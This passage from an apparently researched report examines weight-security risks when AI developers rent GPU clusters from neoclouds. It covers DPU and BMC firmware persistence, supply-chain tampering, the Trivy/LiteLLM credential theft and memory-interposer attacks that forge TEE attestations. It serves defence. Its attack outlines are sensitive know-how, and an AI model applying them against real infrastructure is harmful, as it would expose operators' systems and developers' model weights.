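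| DPU mode | Runs its own operating system, which controls network traffic | Trusted | DPU models |
| Zero-trust mode | Works as in DPU mode, but restricts the server | Not trusted | None |

The default makes sense in a company's own data centre, where the server administrator works for the company. On bare metal, the administrator is usually the tenant, so the default gives access to the person the provider wants to keep out.

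In the default mode, the server has a private link, called RShim, to the card's processor. According to Nanos and colleagues, this link gives access to the firewall, the traffic rules and the software that keeps tenants' virtual networks apart. A tenant could also use Nvidia's documented procedure to install a new operating system on the card. That system would still be there for the next tenant, because reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't replace the one on the card.

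According to Nvidia's documentation, the server's administrator can also switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode, unless the operator has locked that option. After a reset, the card's operating system and any firewall on it would no longer be running. The tenant might still be unable to reach other customers if the provider also separates them in its network switches, which is a good reason to enforce the separation on both the card and the switches.

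Zero-trust mode can close RShim, restrict firmware flashing from the server, stop the server from taking control of the network port, block a diagnostic tracer and hide hardware counters. The first two matter most for preventing persistence. An operator can apply each restriction separately, so a customer should ask which ones are active. Nvidia's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets these restrictions, says that closing RShim requires a power cycle, so RShim stays open until then even if the operator has changed the setting.

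Nvidia doesn't support zero-trust restrictions in NIC mode. Armada's *BlueField-3 (BF3)*, documentation from a data-centre software vendor, lists networking between GPUs over Ethernet as the main use of that mode. In some GPU clusters, the provider may therefore restrict the tenant's access to the DPU on the frontend network but not to the cards on the backend. Those cards have less software to infect because their processors are unused, but the provider still needs to reflash their firmware.

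Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim from inside tenants' environments at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. They don't name the provider or report using the link to enter the card. These checks are too few to estimate a rate, but that server is unlikely to be the only one, because the unsafe setting is the default.

### Cleaning a server and what it costs

The first defence is to keep tenants away from the firmware. In *CoreWeave*, their ClusterMAX 2.0 review of the company, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that it disables both internal connections between the server and its BMC. CoreWeave's management network lets BMCs communicate with the control plane but not with each other. Very large customers can reach BMCs through a controlled gateway that restricts them to their own machines. Some other neoclouds give customers direct access to BMCs, and Nanos and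 colleagues saw information about other tenants through management networks that providers had left open.

The next defences are signed firmware and a hardware root of trust, but the Supermicro flaws show why a provider shouldn't rely on them alone. The provider should also reflash every component between tenants, even those that show no sign of compromise. Reflashing can still fail if the update runs through the BMC's own operating system, because malicious firmware there could report a successful update and leave itself in place. A root of trust that covers the whole start-up process would make it much harder for malicious firmware to survive this way.

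Measurement lets the provider check the result. Each component reports a fingerprint of its firmware, which the provider compares with a list of approved versions. The report is trustworthy only if protected hardware produces it, as with remote attestation of running software. CoreWeave checks firmware this way and starts each server from a clean system image after a repair or a change of tenant. The review doesn't specify whether CoreWeave also reflashes every component each time.

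Armada's software sets the DPU to zero-trust mode and provisions it before installing the server's operating system, and gives the tenant no access until both steps are done. A tenant with earlier access could alter the DPU before the restrictions took effect.

Providers earn nothing from a server's GPUs while they clean it. In the Cloudborne test, SoftLayer took about 45 minutes to prepare a server without reflashing the BMC. Reflashing adds restarts, and Supermicro warns that some boards need a transitional firmware version before the fixed one. If thorough cleaning took an extra hour, a provider charging $3 per GPU-hour would lose $24 in rent on an eight-GPU server. A provider that rents the server for three hours at a time would lose a quarter of its rentable time, while one that rents it by the month would lose about 0.1%. Providers that rent by the hour have the most handovers between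 tenants, so they have the strongest reason to skip the cleaning.

### When one developer keeps the machines for years

A frontier developer that rents a site for five years has few handovers. It can insist on a full reflash at the start, which also removes some kinds of tampering done before delivery, and can easily pay for the time this takes. Machines will still change during the lease, because hardware fails and has to be replaced.

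Nanos, Nishball and Patel cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of the same size would have about 14,000 interruptions over a five-year lease. Most would probably end with a restart on the same hardware. But if one in ten brought in a replacement server, about 1,400 servers would join a cluster of about 2,000 during the lease. At CoreWeave, repaired servers wait in a queue on a network shared by several tenants before they join a customer's cluster. A spare may therefore have served another tenant, and it needs the same cleaning as a server at a full handover. The developer could also pay for its own pool of spares.

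A long lease also delays cleaning, which usually happens between tenants. Malicious firmware that would have lasted a month on a server that often changes tenants could stay for years on one that doesn't. Updates are harder to schedule too, because each of Supermicro's three rounds of fixes meant taking affected servers out of service, which a developer in the middle of a training run might want to postpone.

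On a site with a single tenant, the developer's own staff and programs become the more likely source of an infection. If an intruder gets root through a minor experiment, they could use an open BMC channel or a DPU in its default mode to hide on that server until the scheduler assigns it to a more important job. Zero-trust mode, closed BMC channels and regular firmware measurements during the lease are therefore worth having.

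A server sent away for repair still has its BMC logs and passwords, and possibly a disk with a checkpoint on it. The developer should erase or remove the disks before the server leaves the site, because the next person to start it may work for someone else.

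## Supply chains behind rapid fleet growth

Many people handle a GPU server before its first tenant logs in, and any of them could alter it. The risk rises when a provider adds machines, buildings and contractors faster than it can check them. CoreWeave's active power grew from about 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 1.5 gigawatts in mid-2026, according to its *2Q26 Results* (2026). It added over 200 megawatts in the third quarter. If a 72-GPU rack needs about 150 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is roughly 14 racks a day.

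### From the chip maker to the customer

The usual route of a rack to a neocloud is well known, although no public filing traces a single rack along it. Nvidia designs the GPU, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. A server maker mounts the GPUs, BMCs and network cards on boards. An integrator, which may be the same company, builds the rack, loads the firmware and tests it, and a freight company takes it to the data centre. The landlord controls the building, and the neocloud's staff or contractors install the rack before the customer gets a login.

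| Who has the rack | Access | What they could alter | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs, factory, signing keys | The chip and the firmware it accepts | Very little outside the company |
| Server maker | Every board before its first start | Components, BMC and start-up firmware | A signed parts list, comparison with a known good board |
| Integrator and freight company | The finished rack, factory passwords | Cards, cables, firmware, serial-number labels | Seals, test logs, serial numbers recorded at dispatch |
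| Landlord | Doors, power, cooling | Disks, cables, the power supply | Door logs, camera footage |
| Neocloud | BMCs, DPUs, switches, control plane | Nearly everything except the chips | Administrator logs, firmware measurements |
| Customer | Usually root on bare metal | The operating system, and any firmware the provider left open | The provider's checks when the machine comes back |

The developer normally has a contract with only one company above it in this chain, the neocloud. The developer will see the server maker's parts list only if the neocloud asked for one when ordering the machines and then passes it on.

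CoreWeave's three largest suppliers, which it doesn't name, accounted for 60% of its purchases in 2025, down from 76% in 2024 and 90% in 2023, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Although its purchases seem to be spreading across more suppliers, every GPU in the fleet still comes from Nvidia because CoreWeave's customers require this in their contracts. Using more server makers protects CoreWeave against a strike or a bad batch at one factory, but not against a flaw in Nvidia's GPUs or drivers. Each server maker also adds another factory where someone could tamper with a board.

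CoreWeave buys components through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contracts that guarantee it capacity. During a shortage, it probably has little leverage to demand extra security documents from suppliers, and smaller neoclouds probably have even less.

Company filings are good evidence for figures like these, since investors can sue a company that misstates them. The risk warnings in those filings are much weaker evidence, because companies list any risk their lawyers can identify. A warning about landlords or suppliers doesn't mean that a problem has occurred.

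### Buildings that belong to someone else

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave leased all its data centres and didn't control how their owners ran them. Depending on the lease, it might not control the backup generators or fuel tanks either. It reviews its landlords' security and requires them to keep two common security certifications, but warns that their measures may not stop an attack.

The number of sites has grown more slowly than the fleet. Fortune (2025) reported 32 data centres when CoreWeave filed to go public in March 2025. The company reported 43 at the end of that year and 51 in mid-2026. In the first half of 2026, the number of sites rose by 19% and active power by about 75%, so new or enlarged sites must be much bigger than the old ones. Fewer sites per GPU should make physical security easier, though a failure at one landlord now affects more machines.

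CoreWeave is also leasing from more landlords and expanding into more countries. By September 2026, more than 1.3 of the 4.6 gigawatts it had contracted were outside its home market, including in India and Indonesia. When it develops a site itself, it has no landlord but is responsible for the builders, and it admits to having little experience of this.

Some of the landlords are former or current Bitcoin miners. On its third-quarter earnings call, CoreWeave (2025) said it had leased about 590 megawatts from one of them, Core Scientific. That is about a third of the power CoreWeave had running in September 2026, although some of the leased capacity may not have been in use by then. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, but the deal ended in October 2025 because Core Scientific's shareholders wanted more than CoreWeave would pay, so CoreWeave still depends on it as a landlord.

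Fluidstack also runs clusters in other companies' buildings. In August 2025, the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf announced that Fluidstack would lease more than 200 megawatts at its site in New York State for ten years. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of the lease payments and received the right to buy about 8% of TeraWulf. At a site like this, one company owns the building, another runs the computers and a third guarantees the rent, and the company whose model runs there may be a fourth.

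Capacity can also pass through several companies, as when Microsoft or a reseller rents from a neocloud. Each extra company adds staff who may hold passwords or take support calls. The final customer may not know who employs them unless its contract requires the provider to name its subcontractors.

These ownership arrangements are well documented, but their effect on security is mostly inferred. A mining hall holds no customer data, so its owner had less reason to invest in door logs, cameras and vetted staff, though some converted sites may have been rebuilt to a high standard. The filings and announcements don't describe any theft of model weights through a landlord or a former mining hall.

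### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

Nvidia owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It also guarantees some of the demand for CoreWeave's GPUs through a $6.3 billion agreement covering unsold capacity, which runs through 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*. By 2026 Nvidia had a wider programme of this kind, in which it guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue on a group of GPUs and takes a share of any revenue above that, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026). The neocloud can still rent the GPUs to anyone.

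Nvidia may soon finance more of the growth. Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nvidia also rents GPUs from neoclouds, according to Nanos and colleagues.

This has security advantages, because Nvidia loses money if its neoclouds fail and has the engineers to help them. Nvidia found the first of the Supermicro signature flaws, and it runs a programme that gives members early, confidential notice of vulnerabilities so they can prepare fixes. Nanos and colleagues recommend that every neocloud join it.

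A neocloud that depends on one company for chips, investment and guaranteed revenue may be reluctant to criticise that company's products publicly or to delay a purchase over a security concern. There is no documented case of this, and the incentive may be weak, since CoreWeave has good reason to report a serious flaw privately. The technical dependence is easier to demonstrate. The NVIDIAScape vulnerability affected providers worldwide at once because they all used the same toolkit.

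### What speed does to the checks

Leaving a finished cluster idle is expensive. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, or about $9 million a day. At $3 per GPU-hour, keeping 10,000 GPUs in testing for an extra week costs about $5 million in lost rent. In November 2026, CoreWeave raised the lower end of its spending forecast because it planned to deliver equipment to customers sooner than expected, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

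This pressure falls most heavily on acceptance tests, which the operator or customer runs before taking over a cluster. A burn-in keeps the machines at full load for hours or days to expose weak components. Other tests measure the network or check each server's settings. CoreWeave describes long burn-ins across many servers at once, with software that finds faulty machines, isolates them and reinstalls healthy ones. It claims that faults that used to cause outages of several days now take minutes to resolve. If that's right, operators can use automation to save much of the time without dropping tests.

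The clearest documented example of a rushed handover is the cluster that the ClusterMAX testers received without an InfiniBand management key. Nanos and colleagues also found no active firewall on its servers, and the provider had to repair the outside network connection before testing could start. A competent acceptance test would have caught these problems within about an hour.

Customers sometimes accept delays. When a contractor building a data centre for CoreWeave fell behind in late 2025, Intrator told analysts that the affected customer had agreed to a new schedule without reducing the value of its contract (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The delay still lowered CoreWeave's revenue in the short term. The customer had little choice, but the episode suggests that a large customer could also agree to wait an extra week for security tests.

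Fast growth also requires new people. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, or about 50 for each data centre, including programmers, salespeople and accountants. Landlords and contractors must therefore do much of the physical work. CoreWeave also runs an early-career apprenticeship programme and says it applies rigorous standards to background checks. We don't know how thoroughly its contractors vet a temporary worker who installs cables for a week. Nanos and colleagues warn that every new supplier brings subcontractors that also need checking, but they don't report any case of a subcontractor tampering with a cluster.

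New operators are joining the market too. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 GPU clouds in October 2024 and 209 in November 2025, though some of the increase probably reflects better tracking. SemiAnalysis's 2024 guide described the dozens of small new neoclouds as relatively inexperienced at running data-centre equipment. Even an honest operator may not know what normal BMC logins look like and so fail to notice abnormal ones.

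### Altered and counterfeit hardware

An attacker with access to a board before delivery could add a chip, replace a network card or load different firmware. An internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the equipment on to its buyers.

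The evidence for implants in servers is much weaker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro motherboards used by almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Bloomberg stood by its story, but in eight years nobody has publicly produced an altered board. That counts strongly against the story as told, though a state that found such a board might have kept it secret.

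Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the servers themselves, to catch smugglers. The case suggests that someone can open an AI server on its way to a buyer and add a device, although a location tracker doesn't read the server's memory.

Counterfeits are much better documented than implants, and their makers mostly want money. In 2020, the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco network switches and found modifications to get past Cisco's authenticity checks, but no backdoor. The danger for a GPU cluster is that counterfeit parts fail early or can't accept genuine security updates. A fake GPU would be hard to pass off because it would have to perform like a real one. A relabelled used GPU, or a copied cable or transceiver, would be much easier to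 sell during a shortage.

An attacker who wants model weights also has easier options than a hardware implant. Altered firmware leaves no extra chip to find, and stolen credentials don't require access to the factory. A state might still prefer an implant for a target with very good software security, so implants belong in the SL5 threat model even though no case is publicly known.

### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromise

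Attacks through software dependencies are far easier to document. Trivy is an open-source scanner that searches software for known flaws. Companies often run it in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish code. These pipelines may hold the keys for publishing software or logging in to a cloud, and a malicious scanner can steal them.

The attack in March 2026 went through several stages:

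- The attackers abused an automated job in Trivy's repository. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, identify a type of job that runs when an outsider proposes a change to the code. Such a job can have access to the project's own credentials, so it is dangerous to let it run the outsider's code.
- Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after an earlier breach, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining ones to overwrite published Trivy code with a malicious version, as NopalCyber (2026) explains.
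- The attackers reused stolen credentials to move to other projects. Semgrep's *Hackers Supply Chain Attack Moves From npm to PyPI* (2026) traces them through automated build jobs, container images and packages for two programming languages.
- On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. Its maintainer, Berri AI, traced the breach to a compromised Trivy scan in its own build process, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

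Malicious versions of LiteLLM searched infected machines for cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and Kubernetes secrets before the Python package index, PyPI, quarantined all versions of the package. The malicious versions could also spread within a Kubernetes cluster and remain after the first installation. The credentials they searched for are the ones an intruder needs to take over a GPU cluster's control plane, and a developer could lose them even if the neocloud's tenant isolation worked properly.

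The evidence for this sequence of events is good. Several security companies analysed the malicious code, Berri AI confirmed the link to Trivy, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) warned organisations to check their systems. The number of victims is much less certain. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the number of exposed organisations in the thousands, but The CyberSec Guru is a small blog, and an exposed organisation hasn't necessarily lost anything.

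The damage may also appear late. According to NopalCyber, the FBI warned on 2 July, 15 weeks after the Trivy attack, that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. Google classifies the group, TeamPCP, as financially motivated. TeamPCP could sell access to a frontier developer's cluster even if it didn't know how to use the model weights.

The case complicates the advice to install updates quickly. Neoclouds running two-year-old software are exposed to known attacks, but the newest version was dangerous here, and a company that updated automatically on 24 March was worse off than one that waited. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes quickly after testing them and delay routine releases for a few days. Companies can also pin each dependency to a cryptographic fingerprint of its code. If an attacker overwrites a published version, the fingerprint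 no longer matches and the build stops.

### Power, cooling and network equipment

Data centres also contain networked computers that control batteries, generators, pumps and power strips. The landlord often manages these computers. An attacker who stops the liquid cooling leaves the operator little time to react. If a rack producing 120 kilowatts of heat lost its cooling but kept running, 100 litres of water around it would warm by about 17°C a minute. The servers should shut down before they suffer damage, but that would stop the training run.

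Researchers have found serious flaws in data-centre power equipment. In 2022, the security company Armis disclosed three flaws in APC Smart-UPS backup power supplies that could let an attacker take control of the devices remotely. In 2023, Trellix reported nine across CyberPower's power-management software and Dataprobe's power strips, and warned that attackers could use them to cut power to data centres. Neither report described an attack on a GPU cloud.

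APC belongs to a French company, and CyberPower is Taiwanese. Much of the political concern is about China, where the public evidence is thinner. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Its unnamed sources didn't say how many devices the experts had found or which companies had made them. An undocumented radio could let someone bypass a firewall, but it could also be a maintenance feature that the maker failed to list.

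Banning all foreign equipment isn't realistic for a GPU cluster. The GPUs come from Taiwan, and Chinese companies such as InnoLight are among the largest makers of the optical transceivers that connect servers. A transceiver has its own small controller, but it is a less attractive target than a BMC. For most facility equipment, a separate network with no route to the servers or the internet gives more protection than a rule about where the equipment was made. But the landlord has to maintain that separation, and remote access for a pump supplier's technicians can undo it.

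### Servers diverted in breach of export controls

American rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling cases show that some companies track their servers poorly. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs worth at least $160 million. According to prosecutors, people in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

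In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people with sending servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, though not all of them necessarily went to China. The indictment alleges that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. These were allegations, and the prosecutors didn't charge Supermicro itself.

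Smuggling doesn't directly threaten a developer whose rack arrives as ordered. But if someone can replace a label or fool an inspector with a dummy server, checking labels and counting servers can't prove that a server is the one that left the factory. A cloud company is also a convenient cover for a smuggler, because its orders for thousands of GPUs don't look unusual. An honest neocloud that buys from a dishonest reseller could lose its supply when investigators intervene.

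The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that customers could choose to use for this.

One method of checking a GPU's location measures how long it takes to answer a signed request from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the GPU must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the GPU seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the GPU's secret key and answers from somewhere else.

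These checks could conflict with limits on outgoing data. If each of 100,000 GPUs sent a one-kilobyte reply every day, the cluster would send out 36.5 gigabytes a year, almost three-quarters of what RAND's SL4 limit would allow for a trillion-parameter model. Weekly checks would reduce this to about 5 gigabytes. A training site with no outside connection, as in the draft SL5 standard, couldn't send these replies and would need another kind of inspection.

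### What a customer can demand and check

Several controls address these risks, but customers can't verify all of them equally well.

| Control | What it can catch | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list with serial numbers | Swapped or missing components | Demand it, then compare it with what the servers report |
| Platform certificates | Many hardware changes after the server leaves the factory | Demand them before the neocloud orders, then check them with root access |
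| Software component list | Machines with a malicious or outdated package | Demand it for the provider's software, check its own software fully |
| Acceptance tests | Faulty parts, wrong settings, unexpected firmware | Attend them, or repeat most of them on bare metal |
| Physical inspection | Added chips or cards, broken seals | Send inspectors, if the contract allows it |
| Second supplier | Shortages, flaws limited to one maker | Ask for a second server maker, accept that most GPUs will be Nvidia's |

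A platform certificate is a parts list that the server maker signs and ties to a security chip on the motherboard. When the server arrives, software compares the installed components with the list. NIST's practice guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates the method on laptops and ordinary servers. The underlying standard also allows additional certificates that record later repairs, which would suit a cluster that receives hundreds of replacement servers.

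The certificate can't reveal tampering before the maker signed it. It may also miss an added chip that doesn't identify itself to the server, and altered firmware could report false serial numbers. It's still a big improvement on a printed label, because a smuggler or thief would need to forge a digital signature as well.

A burn-in test wouldn't detect a carefully altered server, since the attacker wants the server to work well. Acceptance tests catch tampering only if they also compare firmware and components with an approved list. Physical inspection could find an added chip but takes much longer. A 72-GPU rack has 18 server trays and nine switch trays, so at 14 racks a day, CoreWeave would have to open nearly 400 trays to inspect everything.

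Inspecting a sample is cheaper than inspecting every tray, but it is much better at detecting widespread tampering than a targeted attack. If one tray in 20 has an added chip, opening 50 gives a better than 90% chance of finding at least one, assuming the inspectors can recognise it. An attacker who wants the model weights may need to alter only one tray, and in a batch of 1,000, opening 50 gives a 5% chance of including that tray.

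Software component lists can also miss the tools used to build a product. A list for LiteLLM would help a company find every machine with the malicious version, but a list that covers only the finished product might omit Trivy, which was used in the build process. Customers should therefore ask which tools a provider uses to build its software, what credentials those tools can read, and how quickly the provider can replace all of those credentials.

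A developer that pays in advance for a whole site can write these demands into the order, including a week for its own tests before the rent starts. A small customer probably can't, but with root access it can record the serial numbers and firmware versions on the first day, compare them with the vendors' published lists, and repeat the check whenever the provider replaces a machine.

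## Encryption and attestation against an untrusted host

Even if a developer checks every server on delivery, the neocloud and its landlord will have access to the machines for years afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to make that access harmless. The processor and GPU encrypt data while they work on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the server can't read it.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

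Encrypting stored checkpoints doesn't protect a running model, because the GPU has to calculate with the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but it isn't yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore pass through memory unencrypted.

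Confidential computing keeps the readable copy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the server. On current servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. A typical session has five steps:

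1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and measures the code it loads by taking its fingerprint.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, and the processor signs a report containing the measurements and the new public key. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
3. The developer's key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the measurements match software the developer has approved.
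4. If they do, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. The host passes this message along but can't read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The developer also has to decide where to put the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's own key service the most convenient choice, but the provider could use it to decrypt the weights. So could a thief who took over the developer's cloud account and edited the access rules. A developer that rents from a neocloud because it needs GPUs, rather than because it trusts the company, should run its own key server elsewhere. For SL4 and above, RAND calls for the key to stay inside a TEE for its whole life, which is harder to build.

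### What Nvidia's chips protect

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was its first to support confidential computing. Hopper encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A tenant who needed several GPUs could use Protected PCIe mode, which assigns a whole connected group to one tenant and treats the links inside it as private.

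Blackwell, the next generation, adds encryption of GPU memory and NVLink. With the B300, a provider can also divide a connected group of GPUs into confidential sets of one, two, four or eight for different tenants. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that the GPUs' attestation doesn't cover the provider's program that configures the links, or the routing tables in the NVLink switches. Encryption should still hide the traffic if the provider misroutes it, but the tenant can't verify the route and has to trust the provider.

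Nvidia presented its Vera Rubin generation in January 2026 and promised to extend confidential computing across a 72-GPU rack. The detailed independent measurements below are for Blackwell.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from showing a small slowdown, but they also report unfavourable results.

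| Job | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, tuned and patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The GPU calculates as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it crossed an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers packed all the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why training slows down more. *Benchmarking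 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on Hopper that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of delay.

At these rates, a 60-day training run would take up to 68 days with 16-bit numbers and 74 with 8-bit ones. A real frontier run would probably lose more, because it uses thousands of servers and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. Network cards normally read data directly from GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go through CPU memory, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. A 400-gigabit network port can carry 50 gigabytes a second. A new standard, TDISP, would let the confidential virtual machine work directly with a trusted network card, but the necessary hardware and drivers weren't yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

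### Who uses it

Most known designs and deployments are for inference. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design and doesn't describe how Anthropic serves its own models. Anthropic announced the paper in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* and said the aim was better security for both model weights and users' data. According to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast on LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch private inference services by mid-2027.

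The AI developer Cohere already offers one. Cohere's *Security Model* says the goal is that neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere itself can read a customer's prompts during inference. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, has a similar purpose. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches a published version. But Apple designs its own chips and servers for this, so it avoids much of the problem that a neocloud's customer faces.

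No frontier developer is publicly known to have trained a model in confidential mode. The slowdown and the network problem probably explain much of this. A developer on a bare-metal site also gains less from confidential mode because it already controls the host's operating system, though it would still get some protection against a compromised BMC or a technician who tries to copy the server's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design and mention it only as an option for models so sensitive that even the developer's own staff shouldn't have direct access to the weights.

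### Devices between the processor and its memory

That protection depends on the memory encryption. Researchers have broken it several times since 2025 with cheap interposers, devices that fit between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
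| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | An attestation key for SGX, Intel's older type of TEE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of protected Intel virtual machines and forged attestation, with more limited effects on AMD |

WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all exploit the fact that when the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. In WireTap and TEE.fail, an attacker who watches the memory traffic can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use one to reach data stored under the other.

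Intel's older technology for personal computers prevented this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up that protection to cover a terabyte on servers, and that Intel says it can't repair existing processors with an update.

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system to place the data they wanted on the memory module they were monitoring. They recovered the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations from a single signing operation, and could then sign false reports that passed as genuine.

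This also undermined Nvidia's protection, although they never touched a GPU's memory. They presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it were their own, and passed the check while running the work without protection. A customer who released model weights to that machine would have given them to the attacker.

DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, is easier to use and harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers. Those needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, whereas DDRop uses a small board that runs at full speed. The board discards selected writes to encrypted memory, so the processor reads old data and cannot tell that it is old (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). On Intel servers, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses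 Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attacker needs software control of the server and brief physical access, and that the researchers have released the design and code.

### When someone else owns the building

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its technology. AMD said the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced that it planned no fix. Both companies repeated the argument after DDRop.

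The reply is consistent with the threat models for confidential computing, which have always excluded physical attacks, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes. It is also reasonable for a company that owns and guards its data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) finds no realistic prospect of a hardware fix for now, but notes that an attacker has to install the device on the machine itself, so a well-guarded building offers real protection.

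But a developer that rents its machines wants confidential computing because it doesn't fully trust the people in the building. In a leased hall, the landlord controls the doors, and the neocloud's technicians open the servers and run the BMCs. A technician sent to replace a faulty memory module could plausibly get the few minutes with the machine and the software control that DDRop requires. For SL4, RAND calls for a TEE that includes protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their processors don't have this protection, so guards, cameras and locked racks have to provide it.

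Guarding the developer's own servers isn't enough, because an attacker could buy a suitable machine, extract its attestation key in a workshop and use it to request the decryption key for the model weights. A key server that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would send the decryption key. The attacker would still need a way to reach the key server and a copy of the encrypted weights, but a malicious host might have both.

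Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only individual processors they know to be in secure places. This is awkward for a public service whose machines change daily, but should be fairly easy for a developer that rents one site for years and already has a parts list, as long as someone updates the list whenever the neocloud swaps a server.

Such a list wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from diverting a connection after a genuine check. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affected Private Processing, the system Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp.

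### Attacks through software alone

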